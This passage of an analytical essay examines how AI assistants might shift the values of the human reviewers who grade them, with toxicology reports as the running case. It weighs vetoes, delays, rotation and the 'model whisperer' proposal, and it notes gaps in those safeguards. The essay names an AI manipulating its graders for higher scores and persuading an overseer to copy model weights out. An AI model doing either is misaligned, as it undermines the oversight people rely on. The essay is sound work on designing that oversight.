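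The evidence will often remain mixed, so the choice also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the change is corruption, *C* the cost of accepting corruption, and *L* the cost of rejecting learning. Restoring the old criteria has the lower expected cost when *pC* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *C*).

If accepting corruption would be four times as costly, the laboratory should restore the old criteria whenever the chance of corruption is above 20%.

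If it wrongly accepts her new standard, reports that misuse read-across will pass, and a harmful solvent may stay in drinking water. Her grades will also train the system to write more such reports, which she and her colleagues will then read. If it wrongly restores the old standard, it will fail sound reports and cause unnecessary animal tests. Reviewers may also learn to hide changes of mind. For read-across, wrongly accepting the change looks worse. But if she had begun to fail reports for a danger she used to overlook, restoring the old standard would be riskier.

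## Whether earlier values should bind a later self

Suppose the laboratory's investigation finds no factual mistake. The reviewer knows how often read-across goes wrong, and would have given the same error rate last year. But she now cares more about the animals that die in toxicity tests, and accepts a slightly higher risk to people to spare them. No toxicologist can say which standard is correct. If the laboratory restores the old one, it gives last year's reviewer authority over this year's, and must justify doing so.

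### Ulysses and Ahab

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) describes asking graduate students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. People who make a *Ulysses contract* ask others to overrule what they will want later. The social theorist Jon Elster explains in *Ulysses Revisited* (2009) that people bind themselves against passion, changing preferences and inconsistency over time. They may remove an option, make it more expensive, or put it behind a delay. Ulysses expected his passion to end once the ship had sailed past the Sirens, whereas the reviewer's preferences have changed, perhaps permanently.

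In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) found even seemingly easy cases difficult. He recalled a film of *Moby Dick* in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg, though Ahab begs them not to. Schelling first thought the sailors were obviously right, because in Ahab's place he would thank them afterwards. Then he noticed that this was easy to say when nobody was about to burn him. He decided that he had no way to weigh an hour of extreme pain against the years of life Ahab would gain, and that he was just siding with the Ahab who wanted to live.

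He noticed the same bias in his thoughts about people who refuse to get up in the morning. He wrote about them only when he was awake, so nobody spoke for the person who wanted to stay in bed. A laboratory that writes binding rules in January has the same problem, because next year's reviewers can't help write them.

Usually one self plans ahead and tries to restrain another that thinks only about the present. Elster suggested treating the planner as the authentic self. This works for Ulysses, but not for last year's reviewer and this year's, because both can plan, argue and write rules. Schelling thought that both selves could be authentic, which leaves the problem of dealing fairly with two people who have opposite needs.

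American law, as Schelling described it, gives almost no force to promises people make to themselves. A health farm can't hold a guest who asks to leave, even if the guest signed up in order to be held. Schelling saw this as a gap and imagined ways to fill it, but he also saw dangers. The wrong self might bind the other first, so that Mr Hyde could oblige Dr Jekyll to keep the potion in the house. People may also learn something new after they commit. Someone who has arranged to pay a large fine for smoking might find out that they are terminally ill, or that a harmless tobacco now exists. Schelling asked how anyone could design a way out for such cases when the commitment was meant to be inescapable.

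### The young Russian

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a case in which nothing clouds the later self's judgment. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He wants the peasants to have the land but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

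Parfit thinks that the person who received a promise can normally release the person who made it. If a general orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later order, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat. So the wife can refuse her middle-aged husband only if she thinks she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married, and that her husband can't speak for him.

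Parfit argued in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) that past commitments become less binding as a person's connections to their past weaken. In his theory of personal identity, a person's survival over time consists of such connections, including memories, intentions and character, which can be stronger or weaker. When they become weak enough, it can be natural to speak of an earlier and a later self. In a later example, a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty. Parfit thinks the man may no longer deserve punishment.

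The theory therefore helps the wife's case more than the young man's. If her husband has changed so much that he can't release her, the young man gave away land that would belong to somebody else. Parfit mentions a similar objection, that a person who promises on behalf of all their later selves may be able to bind only their present self. He also compares our future selves to future generations, who have no vote and whose interests need protection.

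A year of grading reports hardly turns a reviewer into a new person. Parfit says that our connections to ourselves tomorrow may not be much closer than our connections to ourselves next year. If last year's reviewer and this year's are the same person, the general's second order is the better comparison, and the reviewer's present judgment should stand.

However, the reviewer's decisions also affect other people. Suppose the company has told the public that its reports on drinking water meet a published standard. People may rely on that statement, and she can't release the company from it by changing her mind. This is a good reason to keep the old standard for now, but the standard's authority comes from the public rather than from the reviewer's earlier self. The company could change the standard openly, after consulting the people who drink the water.

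### Directives for people with dementia

Doctors face a similar question when a patient has signed an advance directive, a document stating which treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the orthodox view is that doctors should follow the directive first, before trying to work out what the patient would have wanted or what would be best for them.

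The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended following an advance directive even when the patient now wants something else. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986) begins by asking why we let people make choices that are bad for them. If the reason is that people usually know their own interests best, an advance directive has little force, because people are poor judges of a condition they have never been in. Dworkin preferred a different reason, that autonomy lets people shape a whole life, including its end, according to their own values.

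Dworkin tested the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one. He asks for one when he is about to die. If he is competent, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give him the blood, even if they are confident he will be appalled tomorrow. But if an accident has deranged him, and he would recover his senses and his faith after a transfusion, giving him one would violate his autonomy. In both cases he wants the blood and would later regret it, but only a competent person can cancel his own earlier decision.

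Dworkin concluded that respect for autonomy requires doctors to follow a directive a person made while competent, even if that person later develops dementia and pleads for treatment. He called the consequences austere. He accepted that there might be humane reasons to treat the patient anyway, but thought doing so would violate the patient's autonomy.

This argument gives very little support to a laboratory that wants to overrule its reviewer. She can still reason and organise her decisions around her values, so on Dworkin's account her new judgment replaces the old one. The laboratory would have to show that a year with the assistant had damaged her capacity to judge, and a different verdict on read-across isn't enough to show that. Dworkin also required a past decision made with the present circumstances in mind. A frozen model's prediction of how last year's reviewer would have graded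 a new kind of output doesn't meet that requirement, because it is a guess at what she would have decided.

Dworkin discussed Margo, a real patient with dementia whom a medical student had described. She recognised nobody but seemed full of childish delight. Dworkin imagined that she had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment and now had an easily curable pneumonia. He would follow the directive and let her die. The law professor Rebecca Dresser thinks he gave past decisions too much power, even over patients with dementia. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard such directives when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

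In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) reports that people often overestimate how much illness or injury would reduce their well-being, and that many who become disabled adapt and enjoy their lives more than others expect. The values behind a directive may also mean nothing to the patient by the time it applies. Overseers could make similar mistakes. Last year's reviewer may have assumed that anyone who accepted read-across must have become careless, because she couldn't imagine a good reason to accept it.

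In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska takes a position between these two. She disputes Dworkin's claim that patients with dementia have lost the capacity for autonomy, arguing that some can still value things, which is more than enjoying them. If even a patient who has forgotten much of her life may have values that deserve respect, a healthy reviewer's new values must carry some weight.

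### What people with bipolar disorder want

Many people with bipolar disorder have had to consider in practice whether their earlier values should bind a later self. In a *self-binding directive*, a person tells doctors in advance to treat them during a future episode of severe illness even if they refuse at the time. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

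Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis, 77% thought self-binding was definitely or probably a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against it. The researchers studied 565 people's written reasons. Of the 463 supporters among them, 89% said their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. One wrote that they wanted to die when depressed but not when well. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide.

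About half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, for example that a directive might be out of date by the time it was needed. Four in ten said their thinking when unwell was still valid. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and another described being happy and productive when manic and making important progress in life.

Only about 6% of the mailing list completed the survey, and the question began by saying that some people thought self-binding was a good idea, so true support may be lower. But many supporters had first-hand experience of compulsory treatment. About 36% had been formally detained, compared with 25% of opponents. The earlier analysis of the same survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, also found more interest in self-binding among people who had experienced compulsory treatment.

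Their situation is easier than the reviewer's in several ways. Most have been ill before, so they can describe from experience how illness impairs their judgment. A doctor can check for signs such as psychosis without first deciding whether the person's latest choice is good. Severe episodes also usually end, and the person can then say whether the doctors did the right thing.

A reviewer whose values are changing for the first time has no earlier episode to learn from. She may never change back, and the only sign of a problem may be that she disagrees with her earlier self. The young Russian effectively made disagreement his test when he told his wife to treat the loss of his ideals as his death. Such a test would count even a well-reasoned change of mind as a loss. The opponents in the survey show that people can dispute what counts as impairment even in a recognised illness, and agreeing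 on what counts as impairment in a change of values would be much harder.

### Growing into new values

If toxicologists in 1950 could have bound their successors to their own view of how much animals matter, the reviewer would have had no say in the question. Binding would have prevented the profession from coming to care more about animals as well as less.

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who try to acquire values they don't yet fully have. A student taking a course in classical music may hardly enjoy the music at first but suspect that it is worth loving. She treats the listener she hopes to become as a better judge than she is now. This is a good reason to let the later self decide, but only when the earlier self wanted to learn. It applies to the idealised human who chooses to sit with dying patients and comes back with different views about treatment,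 but it doesn't obviously apply to a reviewer who took a job grading reports and ended up with new views about animals.

The philosopher L. A. Paul is more doubtful that either self can judge. In a *transformative experience*, such as becoming a parent, people learn what something is like only by going through it, and it may change what they value. They lack the knowledge to judge the change beforehand, and afterwards they judge it with the values it gave them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, reports that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used this point against a common test for government "nudges", which is whether people approve of the result by their own standards. People may approve only because the nudge changed their values.

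In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) gives a person's past, present and future selves each a share in the decision. He assigns numbers to how much each self values each option, gives each self a weight, and chooses the option with the highest weighted average. In a plainer summary, *Choosing for changing selves I*, he describes himself as a collective of selves with different values.

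In one of his examples, Aneri has to choose between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. She values independence, so the conservation job suits her better now. But she expects police work to make her value conformity more, and she would then be slightly happier as a police officer than she would be in conservation. With invented scores out of 10, her choice might look like this:

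| Option | Aneri now | Aneri after some years in that job |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 8 | 8 |
| Police | 3 | 9 |

If she gives her present self a weight of *w* and her future self the rest, conservation scores 8 and the police score

3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*.

At equal weights, joining the police scores 6, so she should choose conservation. She should join the police only if her present self gets less than one-sixth of the weight.

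The laboratory could average the ratings of last year's reviewer and this year's in the same way. Suppose last year's reviewer would have rated allowing read-across at 2 and forbidding it at 7, while this year's rates allowing it at 8 and forbidding it at 5. The laboratory should forbid it only if last year's ratings get more than 37.5% of the weight. Unlike a simple veto, this method takes account of how strongly each self feels.

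However, someone has to choose the weights, and half of Pettigrew's book is about how to do that. The scores also have to mean the same thing for both selves, and neither self is a neutral judge of the weights or the scales. If this year's reviewer used numbers twice as large, 16 and 10, last year's values would need about 55% of the weight to win.

An AI system could also exploit the averaging. Just as police work changes Aneri until she likes it, an assistant could change a reviewer until she gives its output a 10. The more weight the laboratory gives to the reviewer's future self, the higher this change would score in the average.

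### Which values should an AI system serve?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem formally. In a standard mathematical model of an AI system's decisions, the system takes actions that change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a second changing quantity, θ, for the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process:

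*M* = ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*⟩.

*S* is the set of possible states of the world, Θ the set of possible cognitive states, and *A* the set of actions open to the AI. *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that action *a* will move the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′. Each cognitive state has its own reward function *R*, so the same step can get different scores under different θ. Sometimes no single way of behaving is best under the reward function of every θ the person could reach, so someone has to choose which reward functions count.

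In their simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now scores each such step at −100, but as a believer he would score it at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the AI shows him conspiracy theories for three steps. If Bob scores each step when it happens, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him scores higher than doing nothing. If he scores all three steps at the end, the total is 300. Leaving him alone scores higher only under his original values, which give converting him a total of −300.

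Those original values would be a bad guide if Bob had started as a believer. The AI would then keep him one, and would pull him back if he happened to recover. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. They compare eight possible objectives and find a case in which each goes wrong:

| Objective | Whose values score each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
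| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores every objection they had along the way |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Locks those values in |
| Natural shifts | Those they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them improve further |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that moment, but the AI may not alter how their values develop | May leave the AI doing almost nothing |
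| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Serving someone's initial values can change those values. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet, and he will then hate that life. The AI will keep him in it anyway, because it still judges his life by his original values.

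ParetoUD, their own proposal, in effect gives every possible self a veto. The AI may act in a certain way only if the person, in every cognitive state they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as the result of the AI doing nothing. Among the permitted ways of acting, the AI picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. Bob's current self would veto a course that led him to believe conspiracy theories. But if a believer could also veto a course that would cure him of those beliefs, he would keep them.

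Common training methods involve a choice of this kind, even if nobody intends it. Carroll and colleagues liken training on human preferences to the "final" objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. The reviewer likewise grades a report after it has affected her, so a system trained on her grades can get higher ones by changing her as well as by writing a better report.

Toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would with real people. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could make acceptable trade-offs even without a perfect objective, as people do when they help friends whose wishes change.

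They also point out that the same influence can look good if the story changes but the mathematics doesn't. Suppose Bob dislikes the thought of studying history but would come to love it after a few lessons. The numbers could be identical to those for conspiracy theories. Most of us would judge the two cases differently because of how Bob's mind changed, but the model has no explicit way for a person to approve or disapprove of how their mind changes. A rule for overseers that only compared old values with new ones would also miss this difference.

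### A veto, a delay or a reason

A laboratory could give the earlier reviewer's values some authority without letting them settle everything. Suppose she asks to change the written criterion for read-across, or an audit finds that she has already changed it in practice. The laboratory could keep the old criterion regardless (a veto), make her wait four weeks, or require a reason that she would have accepted a year ago. The three rules would deal with the possible causes of the change differently:

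| Cause of the change | Veto | Four-week delay | Acceptable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing enthusiasm | Blocked | Usually blocked | Usually blocked |
| Habit formed over a year | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked, unless she finds an excuse |
| Sound new evidence | Blocked | Allowed late | Allowed |
| New concern for animals | Blocked | Allowed late | Depends on her earlier values |
| Persuasive but false argument | Blocked | Allowed, unless someone finds the error | Probably allowed |

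The veto is the only rule that prevents every kind of corruption, but it also prevents all learning. Its value depends entirely on how good the earlier judgment was. If last year's reviewer was too tolerant of flattery, a veto would preserve that tolerance. A laboratory could limit the damage by letting vetoes expire after a year or two.

The law already imposes delays. Schelling observed that legislatures require several readings of a bill and that some transactions need a period of notice. Such rules stop people from acting on impulses that fade before the wait ends. If half of the remaining passing enthusiasms faded each week, about 6% would survive four weeks. But a habit that took a year to form would hardly weaken in that time, especially if the overseer kept using the assistant. The wait would also delay justified changes by a month, during which the laboratory would fail some good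 reports.

A requirement to give reasons is better at separating good changes from bad ones. Schelling's smoker could easily meet it, because someone who gave up smoking to stay healthy would accept a harmless tobacco as a reason to reconsider. The middle-aged Russian could meet it if he had learned that the document would deliver the land to speculators instead of peasants, since his younger self would have cared about that too. His younger self would not accept "I have got used to being rich" as a reason.

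The reviewer's concern for animals is a harder case. If she already thought last year that needless suffering was bad, and has since learned how painful some of the tests are, her earlier self might well accept her reason for changing. If she cared nothing for animals then, perhaps no argument would have moved her. The rule favours growth that starts from something the person already valued, as with Callard's music student. It would reject changes brought about by Paul's transformative experiences, because the earlier self may be unable to understand the reason for them.

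The laboratory also has to work out what last year's reviewer would have accepted, when it can ask only this year's. It could have reviewers write down in advance what would change their minds, for example "a study comparing read-across with animal tests for kidney damage". If a reason comes up that nobody foresaw, the laboratory could ask new reviewers whose answers on the audit set resemble her old ones whether they accept it. Someone still has to check the facts, because a false but very persuasive argument from the assistant might have persuaded last year's reviewer too. Small changes in her standards can also add up, so the reason should satisfy the first standards she recorded as well as the latest.

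For most changes, a laboratory would probably do best to require a reason and a short delay to check that reason. It could keep the veto for situations that resemble a self-binding directive. Each reviewer would write down which signs should make others distrust her judgment, choosing signs that don't depend on the disputed question. She might write that if she finds fewer than 35 of 50 planted errors, when she normally finds 45, the laboratory should apply her old criteria until her score recovers. A new view about animals would not trigger that rule, even if she might have disliked that view a year earlier.

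## Rotating overseers and limiting their exposure

When a reviewer's values have changed, it can be very hard to say whether the old or new ones should count. A laboratory might therefore try to prevent the assistant from changing her values. It could move her to other work after a few weeks, or let her use the assistant for only part of each week. Rotation helps if influence builds up gradually within a person and does not pass to her successor. If she will return later, the influence also has to fade while she is away.

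### Gradual influence

Suppose the assistant adds 0.5 points to a reviewer's acceptance rate every week, and 90% of the shift she has already built up survives each week. Her shift after *n* weeks is

*s*ₙ = 0.9*s*ₙ₋₁ + 0.5 = 5(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

The shift approaches 5 points but never passes it, because at 5 points she would lose as much each week as she gained. The table compares terms of different lengths, assuming each begins with a completely fresh reviewer.

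| Length of term | Shift at the end | Average shift during the term | Reviewers per year for one post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.7 points | 1.1 points | 13 |
| 8 weeks | 2.8 points | 1.8 points | 6 or 7 |
| 26 weeks | 4.7 points | 3.4 points | 2 |
| 52 weeks | 5.0 points | 4.1 points | 1 |

The average matters most for training, because the company uses grades from the whole term. Eight-week terms cut the average by more than half, but the laboratory has to find and train six or seven people a year to fill one post.

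It could manage with two people alternating eight weeks on and eight weeks off. Each would start a new spell with about 1.5 points left over from the last one and average about 2.8 points while on duty. If both instead used the assistant for half of every week, and half the exposure added half the influence, each would level off at 2.5 points. On these assumptions, limiting hours works slightly better than alternating, and nobody has to relearn the job.

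### Influence in a single conversation

Rotation can also make things worse. Suppose the AI system can win over 2% of people in their first long conversation and has no effect on anyone else. A laboratory that keeps one overseer for a year runs a 2% risk. If it appoints a new overseer every month, twelve people talk to the system, and the chance that it wins over at least one of them is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 21.5%.

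(If success depended on luck in each conversation instead of on the person, only the number of conversations would matter, and rotation would make no difference.)

The harm a susceptible overseer can do depends on their authority and access. A reviewer who grades a twelfth of the year's reports too generously does limited damage, but someone who can approve a model's release or copy its weights to an outside server may cause serious harm with a single decision. A laboratory could require two people to agree on such decisions. If each has an independent 2% chance of being susceptible, the chance that both are is 0.04%. The chance is higher if the same argument tends to work on both.

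### Does influence build up?

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a custom-built chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved people's views by the equivalent of 1 percentage point in a yes-or-no vote. A single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their views moved another group by 21 points.

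The 1-point estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), although a small shift did show up on a finer scale. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings to raise the subject heard more than twice as many of the chatbot's arguments as those with the fewest openings, but they shifted no further.

This is only weak evidence against the model of gradual influence, because participants had so little exposure. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the subject. A reviewer, by contrast, asks her assistant many times a day about the thing she is judging. Her work is more like repeating the open conversation, and the experiment doesn't show what eight weeks of that would do.

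The 21 points fit the single-conversation case uncomfortably well, and they are not an isolated result. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems moved people's agreement 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI. My imaginary 2% would be far too low for policy opinions like these, but persuading someone to betray their employer is presumably much harder.

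Better evidence of build-up comes from feelings about the AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted some versions of the AI to seek a relationship with the user. As the weeks passed, people found these versions less engaging but felt sadder at the end of conversations. Sadness also rose with the other versions, though less steeply.

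In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about this and other trials by the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) says that influence accumulates and can increase with repeated exposure. The trial supports this for attachment, though most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. It provides little evidence on whether their standards of judgment had changed. But a reviewer who has grown attached to her assistant may well resist being rotated away from it.

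### How quickly it fades

The 90% weekly survival rate in the model was an assumption. Several experiments asked people again later, which allows a rough comparison with it:

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left | Survival per week, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, side test on social media | 3 weeks | 60% | 84% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | 36–42% | 79–82% |
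| Hackenburg and colleagues | About 10 months | 14% | 96% |

Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that expressed a favourable view of it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested conversations with GPT-4o about political issues.

No constant rate of decay fits all three. If people lost a fifth of the effect every week, almost none would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found 1.9 of the original 12.9 points. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3. Influence seems to fade quickly at first and then leave a small residue, at least on some topics. In the same project, an AI's effect on charitable donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

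If a residue of 14% of each week's addition never fades and the rest fades as before, a reviewer's shift after eight weeks is about 3.0 points, hardly more than in the original model. After a year it is 7.9 points instead of 5, and it keeps rising by about 3.6 points a year. This strengthens the case for replacing long-serving reviewers and weakens the case for sending them away for a few weeks and bringing them back.

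In one small experiment, a chatbot's effect on people's moral judgments did not fade over two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underqualified relative. A chatbot then tried to change some of the ratings. For acts people had first judged leniently, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of acts they had judged harshly fell by about half a point and stayed down. People found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one that avoided moral topics.

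Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing an overseer's moral judgments, so the result would be worrying if it held up. But the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and noisy ratings tend to move that way anyway when people are asked again. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. They also say in their abstract that the effect strengthened over the two weeks, although the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given right after the conversation.

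### Officials and bribes

Governments have long rotated staff to prevent corruption. In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive on regular rotation in posts vulnerable to corruption. The economist Klaus Abbink tested the idea with students in Bonn in *Staff Rotation* (1999), which became the journal article *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*. In his game, one player, the "firm", could offer money to another, the "official". The official then chose between an honest decision and one that helped the firm, cost the official a little, and took money from everyone else in the room.

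In one version, the same two people played together for thirty rounds. In the other, the software paired players at random each round, so neither knew whom they were facing. Random matching cut the average bribe by 44%, and the share of decisions that favoured the firm fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Firms could no longer reward a helpful official in the next round, and officials had less reason to expect a reward.

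Špalek (2020), in *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, found that rotation had a slightly different effect when officials had committed to reciprocate bribes. Rotation did not reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

These results don't carry over directly to AI oversight, because rotation in the game broke up an exchange of favours and didn't have to undo any change of mind. The nearest equivalent is an assistant that remembers each reviewer and learns which remarks she responds to. Rotation would make it start again with each new reviewer. A laboratory could get much of the same benefit by wiping the assistant's memory of its users, which is much cheaper than replacing staff. Abbink also notes that the experiment left out the drawbacks of rotation, such as training and officials' unfamiliarity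 with their current cases.

### What auditors lose

The drawbacks of rotation dominate the debate about company auditors. Supporters of mandatory rotation argue that long-serving auditors grow too trusting of a client's managers and stop looking closely. Opponents reply that a new auditor doesn't know the business and will miss errors. Many countries now require rotation, but over years rather than weeks. The European Union generally limits an audit firm to ten years with a public-interest client, and the partner in charge to seven.

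In *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, Florio (2024) reviewed 128 studies and classed 43 as favourable to rotation, 41 as unfavourable, 33 as neutral and 11 as mixed. The findings depended partly on the country, the method, and whether the firm or just the partner changed. This tally counts weak and strong studies equally, but it is hard to read as good support for rotation in general.

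Italy has required rotation of audit firms since 1975. Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015) found in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* that incoming auditors there worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year, yet the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. If a toxicology reviewer needed anything like that long to become good at the job, an eight-week term would be far too short.

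Changing only the audit partner keeps more knowledge within the firm. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014) found that Chinese auditors corrected companies' accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. The successor may have noticed things that the old partner had stopped seeing, and the old partner may have worked harder because someone else was about to inspect the files. A laboratory could give reviewers the same incentive to work harder without rotating them, by telling them that a colleague will regrade some of their reports.

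American data are less encouraging. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found no evidence that audit quality declined on average as partners stayed longer, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look helped. They also found that firms had incoming partners shadow outgoing ones. Shadowing preserves knowledge, but an overseer who shadowed a predecessor could easily pick up the predecessor's habits too.

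### Content moderators

Social media moderators do work that is closer to an overseer's, because they read and judge large amounts of harmful material. Repetition alone can affect them through the *illusory truth effect*, in which people find a claim more believable because they have seen it before.

*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, during their working day. The moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. They later judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones, rating 48.5% of the repeated headlines and 45.3% of the new ones as true. The increase was about the same for true and false headlines, so experience in judging content had not protected them.

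In a second experiment with 239 moderators, some rated the headlines for accuracy instead of interest when they first saw them. Repetition then no longer raised their belief in the false ones. Rating for accuracy took almost no extra effort, whereas rotation would have meant training new staff. A general warning that some claims might be false seems less useful, since *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found that it made no detectable difference.

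A laboratory could apply this by having the reviewer mark each important claim as right, wrong or unverified when she first reads it, before she grades the prose or the structure. But the moderators saw each headline only once before the test, and the whole experiment took one session, so we can only guess that the protection would last through two hundred reports. The method also needs claims that are true or false, so it would do less to protect her views on how much risk to accept in drinking water.

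### Model whisperers

A 2025 proposal for handling highly persuasive AI is almost the opposite of rotation. For some time after a developer trained a new model, only people in a new job called *model whisperer* could talk to it. Automated tests and weaker AI systems would examine the model before any human did. Other staff could use it only after it had passed checks for dangerous persuasiveness.

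The whisperers would have no power over anything else in the company. They could not write its code, change access permissions, or later move to another post there, especially one involving model weights or long-term strategy. Each would be paired with someone from a very different background. The two could not talk directly, and one would have to approve each of the model's answers before the other saw it. The model would keep no long-term memory of who they were. A weaker model might also rephrase the answers to remove wording chosen for its effect.

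Contact would be slow and limited to text at first. A whisperer might send less than one message every four minutes, and would take an hour's break after each hour of contact. The company would screen candidates for psychological health, and again about every three months for health and commitment to its mission. Anyone who left would lose access within a day and be asked in an exit interview how favourably they saw AI, what future they hoped for, and whether they were still loyal to human values.

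The proposal explicitly assumes that persuasion is gradual, so that no ten words can take over a person's mind. It also assumes that persuasion isn't infectious, meaning that if a model persuades Alice, she doesn't gain the model's ability to persuade Bob. The third assumption is that neither people nor automated systems can easily detect the manipulation, which the author gave only a 45% chance of being true.

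If a single conversation with the AI can win someone over, it makes sense to let very few people talk to it and to give them no power. The two-person rule helps for the same reason. But if influence builds up slowly, a small permanent staff is the group most likely to drift, and the ban on transfers could keep them in the job for years. Fixed terms with a generous payment at the end would fit the proposal better than indefinite service.

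The speed limit is weaker than it looks, because the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments typically had six exchanges, and a whisperer could fit in two such conversations before the first break. Limiting the length of answers would probably do more. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI to short messages at human typing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its effect fell by 4.2 points to a shift of nearly 10 points, level with debaters who had trained against it. But shorter answers would also give a reviewer fewer of the claims she needs to do her work, and people in the experiments could hardly tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

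Exit interviews are a doubtful safeguard if manipulation is hard to detect. They might reveal that someone had come to worship the model, but people in the dot experiment misjudged which algorithm had influenced them, and a whisperer could sincerely make the same mistake. Interviewers might also mistake sadness at losing access, as in the last week of Kirk and colleagues' trial, for disloyalty. Regrading old cases would better test whether the person's standards had changed.

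As for infection, the proposal only rules out Alice becoming as persuasive as the model. She could still repeat the model's arguments at lunch or in the instructions she leaves for the next person.

### Handing over the job

Rotation loses reviewers' memory of past faults as well as their skill. Suppose the AI assistant confuses milligrams with micrograms for a few months. The reviewers who caught the error will check units for years afterwards. If they have all left when the fault returns a year later, their successors have to discover it again, perhaps after passing a few dangerous reports. Short terms also prevent auditors from comparing a reviewer's judgments with those she made a year ago, because no reviewer stays that long. Replacements may also arrive already influenced by the AI that everyone uses.

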